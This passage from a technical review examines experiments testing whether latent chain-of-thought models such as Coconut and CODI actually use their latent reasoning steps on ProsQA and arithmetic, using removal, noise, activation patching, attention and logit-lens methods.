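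The removal results weaken Hao and colleagues' case for breadth-first search but don't refute it. They inferred the search from what Coconut wrote when they switched it back to text after one or two latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reply that this shows how the model continues a half-finished solution, and that it would have needed no latent thoughts if Hao and colleagues had made it answer immediately. Both observations can be true, since the same model might hold several candidates in a latent thought and still have another way of reaching the answer.

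A surface cue and a search within the layers would explain the unchanged accuracy equally well. Coconut's failure on most of Jin and colleagues' edited questions gives some support to the surface-cue explanation. Removing latent thoughts tests only whether the model needs them, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Early answers in written reasoning

Researchers also use early stopping on large models that write long chains of thought. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) sets out one version of the procedure:

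1. Let the model write its full reasoning, and divide the text into *n* steps.
2. Cut the text off after a step and insert the token that ends the model's thinking.
3. Add a short phrase that introduces the answer, and record what the model gives.
4. Repeat for every step, and once with no reasoning at all.

This produces a sequence of *n* + 1 answers, from A₀ with no steps to Aₙ with all of them. We can use the sequence to identify a first match and a stable match.

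*Concise-9B* (2026) applies a measure close to stable match to reasoning of up to about 32,000 tokens, forcing an answer every 2,048 tokens. The answer stopped changing before the end in 88% of cases on one set of problems and 83% on the other. In half of all cases, it settled within the first 36% of the reasoning. The share of reasoning that came after the answer settled was about two-thirds when the final answer was correct and 59% when it was wrong. Models therefore often settle on wrong answers early too, and continue checking them without correcting them.

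The models were slow to state these answers in their reasoning. Before a model wrote something like "the answer is" that it didn't later contradict, its forced answers already agreed with its final one 65–86% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 93–100% of the time. A reader would therefore often think the question was still open when the model could already give its final answer.

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) instead measures how far through the written steps the correct answer first appears, as a share of all the steps. In one example, a model reached the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. The more capable Qwen3-8B was not substantially better on this measure than a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

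These findings are much weaker evidence of a bypass than the ProsQA results. Coconut gives the same answer on ProsQA even without latent thoughts. A model that settles on its answer a third of the way through a long text may have needed everything up to that point, with only the rest being unnecessary. The measurements in *Concise-9B* begin after 2,048 tokens, so they can't show whether a model knew the answer before it started reasoning.

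A model forced to answer early may also finish the problem only when it is interrupted. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which uses the method on multiple-choice questions, notes that the model can draw on the hidden states from all the earlier text and has a few more forward passes before it answers. The test therefore measures how early a model can give its final answer, which could be well before it would have settled on that answer by itself.

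*OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that several models kept reasoning in the answer section after an experimenter ended their thinking, especially when the cut came very early. This makes a model seem to need fewer reasoning steps than it does, and it resembles what the perturbed Coconut model probably did on arithmetic. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reliably gave only an answer when instructed to.

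Results differ on harder problems. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied competition mathematics by letting models continue from a partial chain of thought instead of forcing an answer. They define a partial chain's potential as the probability that the model goes on to reach the correct answer, and estimate it from 128 continuations. If the written steps didn't help the model reach the answer, the potential should be about the same at every point in the chain.

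The chance of success often changed sharply over the course of a reasoning chain. Across six models, between 36% and 62% of successful chains contained a short passage that greatly increased this chance, such as an observation that the problem was symmetrical. In up to 20% of successful chains, the chance stayed near zero until a late jump, which Bachmann and colleagues attribute mostly to lucky guesses. They also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning. As little as the first 20% was enough for the weaker models to solve some problems they could not solve alone, so the text must have contained something they could use.

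The results cover only problems that a model sometimes gets wrong, because the potential of an easy problem is already close to its maximum at the start. Even on the problems covered, the steps in a flat stretch may still be necessary. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication, which a model may get right every time but still have to write out.

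## Does the content of the steps affect the answer? Replacing, corrupting and patching them

Coconut keeps its accuracy on ProsQA without latent thoughts, but a model can use steps it doesn't need, like the hypothetical redundant model with two routes to the same answer. To test premise 3, that the content of the steps affects the answer, experimenters have to keep the latent thoughts and change their content.

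A toy model makes the difference concrete. Suppose a model chooses between lempus and scrompus by adding two scores, one that comes directly from the question and one from its latent thoughts. A positive score favours lempus and a negative one favours scrompus. If the total is *m*, the model gives lempus the probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

| Condition | Direct score | Latent score | Total | Probability of lempus |
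|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes intact | 4 | 3 | 7 | 99.9% |
| No latent thoughts | 4 | 0 | 4 | 98.2% |
| No direct route | 0 | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Misleading latent thoughts | 4 | −3 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Misleading latent thoughts, twice as strong | 4 | −6 | −2 | 11.9% |

Without either route, the model is still confident in the right answer. Misleading latent thoughts make it much less confident, but it still picks lempus until they are twice as strong. An experimenter who changed only the latent thoughts and counted correct answers would see no effect until the last row.

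### Average latent thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe averaged each model's latent thoughts at each of the six positions over a benchmark's validation questions. On the test questions, they then replaced the model's own latent thoughts with these averages, which contain nothing specific to the question being answered. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Arithmetic | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
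|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −26.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | −31.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | −5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama | −25.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

On arithmetic, Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 33.1% to about 7%. Both Llama models end up at 30% or 31%, about the same as the No-CoT Llama. Coconut loses little on Llama because it started only 5.6 points ahead of No-CoT.

The zeros on ProsQA would be uninformative if the latent thoughts were nearly identical for every question, because averaging would then barely change them. Aswal and colleagues found that differences between questions account for 69% of the variance in the latent thoughts of Coconut on GPT-2, so averaging removes a lot of question-specific content, and the model answers just as well without it. The figure is only 0.4% for their perturbed version of Coconut, so the same test would be almost uninformative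 there.

The latent thoughts could contain useful information for ProsQA despite the zeros, if the model also gets that information from the question. An average vector is neutral, like a latent score of zero in the toy model. It removes support for lempus without adding any for scrompus, so a model that could also use the question would lose no accuracy. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore go slightly too far when they take the zeros as evidence that the latent thoughts contain no useful information.

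Aswal and colleagues split each latent thought into three parts: the average for its position, the average for its question, and a remainder specific to both. They then removed or kept one part at a time. On arithmetic, removing the remainder hurt the GPT-2 models most, and removing the position average hurt them least. We would expect this if successive latent thoughts held different intermediate results. On ProsQA, all of these changes had little effect on Coconut or CODI.

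Pause-as-thought, the control with fixed learned tokens, was the exception on ProsQA. Deleting its thought positions doesn't reduce its accuracy, but when those positions are present, it needs the question average to stay accurate. The model seems to use steps that it could do without. Alternatively, the altered states may have disrupted the model because they were so unlike anything from training, regardless of what information they had lost.

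### Latent thoughts from another question

Unlike an average, which doesn't point to any particular answer, latent thoughts from another question might point to a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped reasoning steps between questions in MMLU, an exam benchmark with four options per question. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using written steps in one condition and five latent thoughts in the other. All figures are percentages.

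| Model | CoT: own steps | CoT: swapped | CoT: answers changed | Coconut: own steps | Coconut: swapped | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

Swapping the text sharply reduces CoT accuracy, whereas swapping the latent thoughts reduces Coconut's by at most 3.4 points. Llama 2's CoT figure of 75.2% may be an error, since it is identical to Qwen's and nearly twice Llama 2's own score with latent thoughts.

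The CoT results also don't show that the models follow the swapped reasoning. A model that just copied the answer from another question's solution would be right about 25% of the time and change its answer about 75% of the time. Llama 2 and Falcon come very close to both numbers. They may be copying the result from the last line, as Liu's small models did on arithmetic.

The latent thoughts seem to have some influence. Llama 3's accuracy stayed about the same after the swap, but nearly 18% of its answers changed, so the swap must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. The content of the latent thoughts therefore affected those answers, unless answers vary that much between identical runs. Zhang and colleagues allow for "at most a weak directional bias" from the latent thoughts.

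However, these models were trained to use latent thoughts on PrOntoQA, not on exam questions. Their latent thoughts may contain nothing useful about an exam question, so swapping them could be harmless even if the models rely on them for logic puzzles. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ProsQA.

### Random noise

Cui and colleagues tested ProsQA directly. Once the latent phase was over, they added noise to the latent embedding and let the model answer. The noise in each dimension came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. For comparison, they added the same noise to the token just before the answer in a CoT model. These are the ProsQA accuracies in per cent:

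| Method | GPT-2, clean | GPT-2, noise | Llama, clean | Llama, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8 | 89.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 80.8 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 77.5 | 46.8 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| CoT | 81.0 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

Cui and colleagues contrast the collapse of CoT with the resilience of most latent models, and infer that the latent models take shortcuts. But this much noise is a very blunt instrument. A random vector with standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions has a length of about

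σ√d

which is 100 × √768, or roughly 2,770, for GPT-2. The original latent embeddings have an average length of 24.4. In Llama, the noise is about 4,530 long and the original embeddings 44.1. The noise is more than 100 times as long as the vector in both models, so almost nothing of the original is left.

Transformer layers rescale each vector to a standard size before computing attention, which makes it less surprising that Coconut survives this test. An enormous vector has much the same effect as an ordinary-sized one that points in a random direction, so the test amounts to replacing the latent thought with random content.

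CoT's score of 0% is harder to interpret. A model that could no longer reason but could still write an answer would name one of the two options and be right about half the time. To score 0%, it would have to pick the wrong option every time or name neither. The second is far more likely, which suggests that the noise broke the model's output rather than its reasoning. The noise also hits only one token, leaving the earlier written steps intact. CoLaR's scores of 46.8% and 60.9% look more like a real loss of information because they are close to chance.

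Surviving such strong noise is thus fairly good evidence that a model doesn't rely on its steps, but a collapse is poor evidence that it does. For Coconut on GPT-2, though, it is unclear how much accuracy survives. The main results give 89.0% with noise, while an appendix table comparing it with retrained versions gives 97.8%. Cui and colleagues don't explain the difference, which amounts to 44 of the 500 test questions. Both scores are far above chance, but the lower one would mean that the noise spoiled about one answer in eleven, and the higher one that it had no net effect.

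In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) added noise at increasing strengths to every latent step of Coconut on GPT-2. Arithmetic accuracy dropped as soon as there was any noise, while ProsQA accuracy stayed relatively stable at the same strengths. They argue that a search problem tolerates small deviations in a hidden state, whereas arithmetic requires exact numbers. A simpler explanation is that the model can answer ProsQA questions without the latent thoughts, so damaging them matters little.

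Their CoT model behaved differently, with constant accuracy at low noise and then a sharp drop. Zou and colleagues point out that writing a token resets the error. The model picks the token with the highest score, so noise too weak to change the choice disappears when that token becomes the next input. A latent thought passes its error on to the next step. If a step can multiply an existing error by at most *L*, the expected squared error after *M* steps is no more than

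dσ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᴹ⁻¹⁾)

With L = 1, six latent thoughts can build up six times the squared error of one. Because of this difference, the amount of noise that CoT and latent models withstand doesn't fairly measure how much each relies on its steps. The difference can't explain the gap between arithmetic and ProsQA, however, since Coconut took six latent steps on both.

How important latent thoughts seem also depends on how an experimenter damages them. For Coconut on Llama, arithmetic accuracy falls by 5.8 points when average latent thoughts replace the original ones, by 16.4 with Cui and colleagues' noise, and by 21.1 when Aswal and colleagues delete the latent thoughts. Each group trained its own model, which may account for part of the spread. Unfamiliar inputs can also reduce accuracy in themselves, in addition to removing whatever information the latent thoughts contained.

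### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids artificial vectors, because the inserted states come from a real run of the model. Aswal and colleagues compare three runs:

1. The **clean run** uses the original question, such as the one about Tom.
2. The **corrupted run** uses a partner question from the same benchmark with a different answer, such as the one about Eva.
3. The **patched run** uses the partner question again, but the experimenter copies in the clean run's hidden state at a chosen layer and position.

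If the patched run's output moves towards the clean answer, the copied state must contain something that affects the answer. Aswal and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the clean run's distribution over possible next tokens, and Q is the distribution in one of the other runs. They average the divergence over the tokens of the answer, leaving out any fixed opening words, and define recovery as

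1 − KL(clean‖patched) / KL(clean‖corrupted)

A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean output, 0 means it restores nothing, and a negative value means it moves the output further from the clean one.

This measure is sensitive enough that patching can reveal a route too weak to determine the answer alone. In the toy model, suppose the partner question has a direct score of −4 and a latent score of −3, so the probability of lempus is 0.1%. Copying in the clean latent score of 3 changes the total from −7 to −1 and raises the probability to 26.9%. The model would still answer scrompus, but the recovery is 0.81.

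Aswal and colleagues found that on ProsQA, copying the states at the question positions strongly restored the clean answer in all the GPT-2 models, especially when they copied all the positions at once. This is expected, because copying every question position at an early layer more or less restores the original question. Copying the latent thoughts, one at a time or together, did not restore the clean answer at all.

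On arithmetic, copying all the latent thoughts together gave the best recovery for Coconut, perturbed Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the input came from a different problem. Copying them one at a time restored only a little. The content of the latent thoughts clearly affects these models' arithmetic answers, and the effect comes from several thoughts acting together.

The ProsQA result does not prove that latent thoughts have no influence, because a partner question usually has different names and options. Latent thoughts that favour lempus over scrompus may be unable to affect the answer when the question asks whether Eva is a gerpus or a boompus. Arithmetic lacks this limitation because the model can output any number. The edited questions that Jin and colleagues wrote would be better partners, because both versions have the same options and only one sentence differs.

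An average over the test set can also hide a strong effect on a few questions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' model needed its latent thoughts on 17 of 500 test questions. If patching fully restored the answer on those 17 and did nothing on the rest, the average recovery would be only 0.034. Aswal and colleagues suggest something similar for perturbed Coconut. Patching its latent thoughts restored nothing, although removing them lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points.

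Patching parts of a layer separately did have small effects. Each layer adds two outputs to the running hidden state, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network that processes each position on its own. Copying only the attention outputs at the thought positions produced a small recovery on ProsQA.

In the Llama experiments on ProsQA, copying Coconut's latent thoughts made the output worse at some layers. On arithmetic, copying them restored almost nothing, although deleting them reduced accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. So the model depends on these latent thoughts for arithmetic, but they can't produce the clean answer when the question is wrong. This could happen if a latent thought held an intermediate result and the last operation also required a number from the question.

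### Is influence a matter of degree?

Latent thoughts could fail to affect ProsQA answers because the model can't respond to them, or because it can respond but their usual effect is too small. To distinguish these possibilities, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in which a change to a latent thought would matter most. They worked as follows:

1. For each question, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent thought. This indicates how to change the vector to alter the probability of the right answer fastest.
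2. Find a small set of directions that together capture 95% of the strength of these gradients across questions.
3. Split the latent thought *h* into the part that lies along these directions, h_B, and the rest, h_R.
4. Replace *h* with h_R + αh_B and see how often the answer changes.

Setting α to 0 deletes the sensitive part, and values up to 100 amplify it. The control applied the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

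Coconut on GPT-2 has about 12 sensitive directions out of 768 on ProsQA and 127 on arithmetic. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive part lowered accuracy while deleting the random part had no effect, which is strong evidence that the model uses the information in these directions. On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part did not affect accuracy. But strongly amplifying it changed significantly more answers than amplifying the random part, in both Coconut and pause-as-thought.

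If anything, the control favored the random directions. The sensitive part makes up only 2.6% of the length of Coconut's latent thoughts on ProsQA, while twelve random directions would typically capture about 12%, so the same α moves the vector nearly five times as far along the random directions. The sensitive directions still changed more answers, so the size of the disturbance is unlikely to explain their effect.

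Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence against classifying latent thoughts as either used or bypassed, which they say Zhang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues do. They think influence is a matter of degree, and that latent thoughts a model doesn't need may still be able to steer its answer.

This is convincing as a claim about what the model can respond to, but premise 3 is about the latent thoughts the model actually produces. Amplifying the sensitive part 100 times makes it 2.6 times as long as the whole original vector, far outside what the model normally generates. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions can push a model into unfamiliar states. On Llama, pause-as-thought barely responded on ProsQA until a sudden jump at α = 100, which they think may be an example of this.

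At ordinary strength, there is only slight evidence that the latent thoughts influence ProsQA answers: the small recovery from attention outputs and possibly the lower of Cui and colleagues' two noise results. "Bypassed" is therefore a good description of how Coconut on GPT-2 usually reaches its ProsQA answers, though it doesn't cover everything the latent thoughts could do.

Perturbed Coconut fits neither description well. The GPT-2 version does worse on ProsQA without its latent thoughts, but neither patching nor the gradient method could locate the part responsible. Aswal and colleagues suspect the signal is spread across the whole vector. But if the drop only reflects a switch to written steps, there may be no such signal.

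## What attention and decoded hidden states can show

Premise 4 of the argument that ProsQA scores show step-by-step reasoning is that the latent thoughts contain the intended chain. Hao and colleagues saw signs of several branches in a single vector, so they thought the latent thoughts contained even more. Other researchers have since measured the model's attention and decoded latent thoughts into words. These methods mostly find the final answer on ProsQA, but they often find the steps on arithmetic.

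### The case for breadth-first search

Hao and colleagues illustrated their case with a question about Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. Their CoT model reached a dead end and then output a rule that wasn't in the question, "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut output a path to an irrelevant concept with one latent thought and a correct solution with two.

To see which branches the model was considering, they inserted the end marker after one latent thought and made it continue in text. The latent thought stands in for the first written step, "Alex is a ...", so the next step should be a rule, and the subject of that rule indicates which branch the model is following. A name usually takes several tokens, so they multiplied the probabilities of its parts. GPT-2 splits gerpus into three, for example, which gives

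P(gerpus) = P(ger) × P(p | ger) × P(us | ger, p)

After one latent thought, the probabilities were spread over several of Alex's concepts, with lempus highest at 0.33. After two, the candidates were concepts two links from Alex, and rorpus had 0.87. Rorpus comes from the grimpus branch, so the model had not simply continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues concluded that the first latent thought had kept several branches open. Across the test set, the second and third candidates had a noticeable share of the probability after one latent thought and a smaller share after two.

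Coconut may spread probability over several rules simply because it doesn't know which one to write. This would happen whether its hidden state holds four branches to explore or too little information to choose one. These probabilities are also measured when Coconut has to write the next step, and it may find the answer differently when it writes no steps.

Hao and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of latent thoughts before the switch to text. This seems to contradict the later finding that removing all the latent thoughts barely lowers accuracy. But accuracy may have risen largely because the model had fewer steps to write out, and GPT-2 often gets written steps wrong. The GPT-2 version of Coconut that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer in three modes scored 94.2% when it answered directly but only 88.2% when it wrote its steps first.

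### Where the answer's attention goes

Attention seems to offer a more direct test, because it is how one position in a transformer gets information from another. Each attention head combines vectors v from the current and earlier positions:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The attention weights α are positive and sum to one. If the model reads its answer from the latent thoughts, one might expect large weights on those positions.

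Cui and colleagues listed the ten tokens with the highest attention weights for each token of Coconut's answer to the question about Eva. They first excluded the top token, which was always an attention sink, a token that draws a lot of attention without being relevant to the answer. For each of the three tokens that make up "gerpus", all ten listed tokens were in the question and none was a latent thought.

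They compared this with an arithmetic problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. When the model produced the answer, 18, most of the ten tokens were latent thoughts.

The contrast fits the removal experiments, but it rests on single examples, and a difference between the answers could also explain it. "Gerpus" is an invented name that appears only in the question, so a model that had already found the answer in its latent thoughts might still attend to the question to copy the spelling. The number 18 appears nowhere in the problem about Janet, so the model could not have copied it from there.

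Researchers also dispute the use of attention weights as evidence in general. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied small recurrent networks on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of how much each word mattered, including the effect of deleting it. For many inputs, very different weights could also produce almost the same prediction.

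Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so a trained model might never use such weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful than the original ones to a simpler network that had to rely on them. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, though not necessarily the only one. Neither side's findings justify treating highly attended tokens as proof of what the model used, because a large weight on a vector of small magnitude may contribute little, and later layers can cancel what an earlier one has copied.

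Aswal and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in latent reasoning models. They measured the attention from the position just before the answer to the thoughts, averaged over all layers and heads. On ProsQA, GPT-2 Coconut put little attention on its latent thoughts, as in the example about Eva. Pause-as-thought attended to its thought positions, although it scores just as well without them. Even an ordinary GPT-2 with no training on the task attended considerably to thought positions that the experimenters inserted.

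A model can also depend heavily on positions it barely attends to. On arithmetic, Coconut on Llama attended to its latent thoughts only slightly more than on ProsQA, but deleting them cut its accuracy by about two-thirds. Attention is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model depends on a position.

### Reading latent thoughts as words

The logit lens examines the latent thought itself instead of attention. It uses the model's output layer to turn a hidden state into word probabilities, even at positions where the model isn't supposed to produce a word.

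Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used it to follow Coconut's latent thoughts on ProsQA. At each step they sorted the concepts in the question into four groups. For the first step about Tom, these would be

- the correct next concept, terpus,
- the wrong neighbour, dumpus,
- the final answer, lempus, and
- everything else.

A model that followed the chain should rank terpus highest first, then brimpus, and lempus only at the end. In their CoT model, the correct next concept did rank highest until the last step. In fine-tuned Coconut, the final answer dominated from the first latent step onward. They take this as evidence that the latent thoughts merely copy the answer.

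The comparison with CoT is weaker evidence than it seems. Just before a CoT model writes a step, its hidden state is used to predict the words of that step, so the logit lens was almost certain to find the correct next concept there. Training never requires the output layer to turn a latent thought into a word, so the thought could represent terpus in a form that the output layer cannot read. The CoT results also come from only 50 questions, compared with 300 for Coconut.

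The finding that the answer is readable so early is better supported, because it agrees with the removal results. The 17 test questions that Coconut got right only with its latent thoughts are an exception. On those questions, the final answer received about 25–35% of the probability and unrelated concepts about 70%, so the model apparently had no settled answer to copy.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rescaled the probabilities so that the concepts in the question summed to one, which hides how likely the model was to output any of those concepts. Aswal and colleagues decoded examples without rescaling, and in these the top token at every latent position of GPT-2 Coconut was the marker that introduces the answer. The two results are compatible, because a model that is ready to answer would rank the answer marker first overall and the answer itself highest among the concepts.

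Aswal and colleagues also tested whether latent thoughts change from one step to the next, as they should if the model moves from terpus to brimpus to lempus. On ProsQA, copying the previous latent thought was usually the best way to predict GPT-2 Coconut's next one. A small neural network predicted the next state better than copying only within the few directions most able to affect the answer. Static latent thoughts are not necessarily useless, though, since Coconut's were also nearly static on arithmetic with Llama, where removing them greatly hurts performance.

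In Hao and colleagues' original figures, one candidate usually leads after the first latent thought, and its lead grows after the second. The figures don't identify this candidate, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that it is the model's final answer. If they are right, the figures show early commitment to an answer rather than exploration.

This can't be literally true if the candidates are the concepts in the example about Alex, because those are one or two links from the person and the right option in ProsQA is always at least three links away.

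### The same pattern with nothing fed back

If the search-like probabilities came from passing latent thoughts from step to step, they should disappear in pause-as-thought, which feeds nothing back. Aswal and colleagues repeated the original measurement on it and on several other models. After *k* thoughts they supplied the word "Every" and recorded the probability of each concept *k* links from the person. They summarised how widely the probability was spread over *N* candidates by its normalised entropy,

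−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_N log₂ p_N) / log₂ N

which is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and 1 when all are equally likely. They also recorded how often the top candidate was a correct one, in per cent. The GPT-2 results include perturbed Coconut, with its altered training schedule.

| Thoughts | Coconut: spread | Coconut: top correct | Pause: spread | Pause: top correct | Perturbed: spread | Perturbed: top correct |
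|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 65.1 | 0.51 | 64.9 | 0.46 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 63.2 | 0.48 | 71.6 | 0.32 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 85.2 | 0.23 | 88.6 | 0.37 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 92.9 | 0.13 | 97.3 | 0.38 | 70.9 |

Coconut shows the expected pattern, in which the spread narrows and errors become less frequent. Pause-as-thought shows it just as clearly. Perturbed Coconut feeds its latent thoughts back exactly as Coconut does, yet its top candidate becomes less reliable as the thoughts accumulate. The pattern therefore follows the training schedule rather than the feedback. On Llama, pause-as-thought again matches Coconut, but the perturbed model's decline in reliability is less clear.

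Further details weaken the original interpretation. After one latent thought, ordinary Coconut gave all the candidates together less than 1% of its probability, compared with 97% in the perturbed model. By the end of its training, ordinary Coconut probably no longer tends to continue with written rules. The wide spread at this stage is therefore across words that the model would almost never write. Coconut's ranking of those words also isn't especially good, since an ordinary GPT-2 with no training on ProsQA put a correct candidate first 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than Coconut did.

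The spread barely changes between the first and second latent thoughts, then falls by almost half at the third. The correct option can also first be a candidate at three links from the person, and in most questions it is three or four links away. The spread would therefore narrow at these depths even in a model that already had the answer without searching for it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's claim that the leading candidate is the final answer may be right for the later steps, though it can't be right for the first two.

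These controls don't rule out a search inside the layers. But if a model with no feedback produces the same probabilities, those probabilities aren't evidence that latent thoughts carry a search from one step to the next.

### Does sampling reveal several paths?

Cui and colleagues looked for breadth-first search in arithmetic, where Coconut does depend on its latent thoughts. They used their modified GPT-2 version, which still writes out the remaining steps when it has fewer latent thoughts than usual. The test worked as follows:

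1. Let the model take between one and five latent steps.
2. Have it write the rest of the solution 100 times, choosing words at random according to their probabilities.
3. Count how many different next steps and final answers appear.
4. Repeat with the first steps written as text, always choosing the most probable word.

The table gives the average number of different results per problem.

| Steps before sampling | Latent: next steps | Latent: final answers | Written: next steps | Written: final answers |
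|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 28.4 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Latent steps leave far more possibilities open than written ones. Cui and colleagues argue that a breadth-first search should accumulate possibilities as it goes deeper, but across the latent steps the number of next steps rises only slightly before it falls. They call this implicit pruning.

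The fall in the number of final answers is weak evidence for pruning. Each latent step leaves one fewer written step in which random choices can differ, so the number would tend to drop anyway, as it does in the written condition. The count of next steps doesn't have this problem because it always covers a single step. But the result contradicts only a strict breadth-first search that never discards a branch. Hao and colleagues themselves described a model that starts with many options and gradually eliminates the wrong ones.

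It is also unclear whether the different continuations are alternatives that the model was tracking or only reflect an imprecise state. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 samples was correct for 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% after one written step. But a model that produces 28 different answers is more likely to include the right one by luck. The most common answer was correct about 44% of the time in both conditions. After five steps, it was correct for 39.4% of problems in the latent condition and 43.6% in the written one. If the extra answers came from a useful search, one would expect the model to favour the right answer more often by the end.

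### Recovering the steps in arithmetic

Removal and patching have shown that latent thoughts affect the answer in arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched these thoughts for complete solutions. In one problem, someone solves three crossword puzzles at ten minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at five minutes each. The benchmark's solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 Coconut and found 30, 40 and 70 as the top tokens at three successive points in the latent phase.

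To check this automatically, they took the ten most probable tokens at each latent position and worked backwards from the final answer. The search succeeded if every number in the solution appeared before the result that depended on it. For problems that GPT-2 Coconut answered correctly, it found

- the benchmark's own solution in 54% of cases,
- that solution or another valid one in 65%, and
- a valid solution in 93% when numbers could also come directly from the question.

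The figure for Coconut on Llama and the two CODI models was between 65% and 71% when numbers from the question were allowed, but only 8% to 17% when they were not, because these models mostly store results rather than the numbers that go into them. Longer solutions were also harder to find. For GPT-2 Coconut, the share found fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

Ten tokens at each position might contain many solutions by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched them for solutions to other problems of the same length. They found one in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with five attempts per problem. They found a valid solution for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong.

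This baseline rules out chance matches, but it doesn't show that the feedback between latent thoughts produced the numbers. Aswal and colleagues measured how often the decoded tokens at a thought position included a correct intermediate result and compared this percentage with accuracy.

| Model | GPT-2: result found | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama: result found | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
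| No training on the task | 0.4 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 7.7 |
| CoT | 28.2 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 53.3 |
| Pause-as-thought | 62.1 | 26.4 | 58.2 | 26.8 |
| Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 72.5 | 33.2 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 42.1 | 30.8 | 9.0 | 51.7 |
| CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 30.2 | 44.6 |

Among the four models with trained thought positions, pause-as-thought has the most readable intermediate results on GPT-2 but the lowest accuracy. On Llama, the perturbed model has the least readable results and the highest accuracy, though its accuracy barely depends on its latent thoughts. Researchers can decode intermediate results from a Llama with no training on the task about as often as from CODI. How easily researchers can read a model's thoughts is therefore a poor guide to how well the thoughts work.

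Dilgren and Wiegreffe also devised a stricter check that doesn't require a known solution. Suppose the top number at a latent position is 17, and the available numbers include 5, 10 and 22. The model might have computed 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. If the 5 in the question is changed to 7, the first calculation gives 15 and the second gives 19, so a new top number that matches either result is evidence for that calculation. In their example with these numbers, 22 − 5 passed all three such tests and 5 + 22 − 10 passed one.

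They applied this to 460 problems with suitable numbers. When GPT-2 Coconut answered correctly, they could assemble a full solution in 93% of cases if each step had to pass at least one of its three tests, and in 67% if each step had to pass all three. The method recovered far fewer solutions from wrong answers and did much worse on the Llama version of Coconut.

Changing the question can show that a latent thought responds as a particular calculation would, but not that the answer depends on that number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite an experiment by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) that gives stronger evidence of this dependence. In CODI on Llama, the third and fifth latent thoughts held the results of the first two steps in three-step problems, and activation patching confirmed that the model needed them. This is good evidence that, for that model and type of problem, the latent thoughts contain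 steps of the intended chain and the model uses them.

When a model's answer depends on its latent thoughts, decoding them can also suggest why it went wrong. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends with $100, and the model must find how much she had at the start. GPT-2 Coconut answered 140 instead of 60. Its decoded thoughts contained the correct intermediate result, 40, but in the later positions 140 ranked well above 60. The model apparently calculated the total allowance correctly, then added it to 100 instead of subtracting it.

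## How training makes a model use or ignore its reasoning steps

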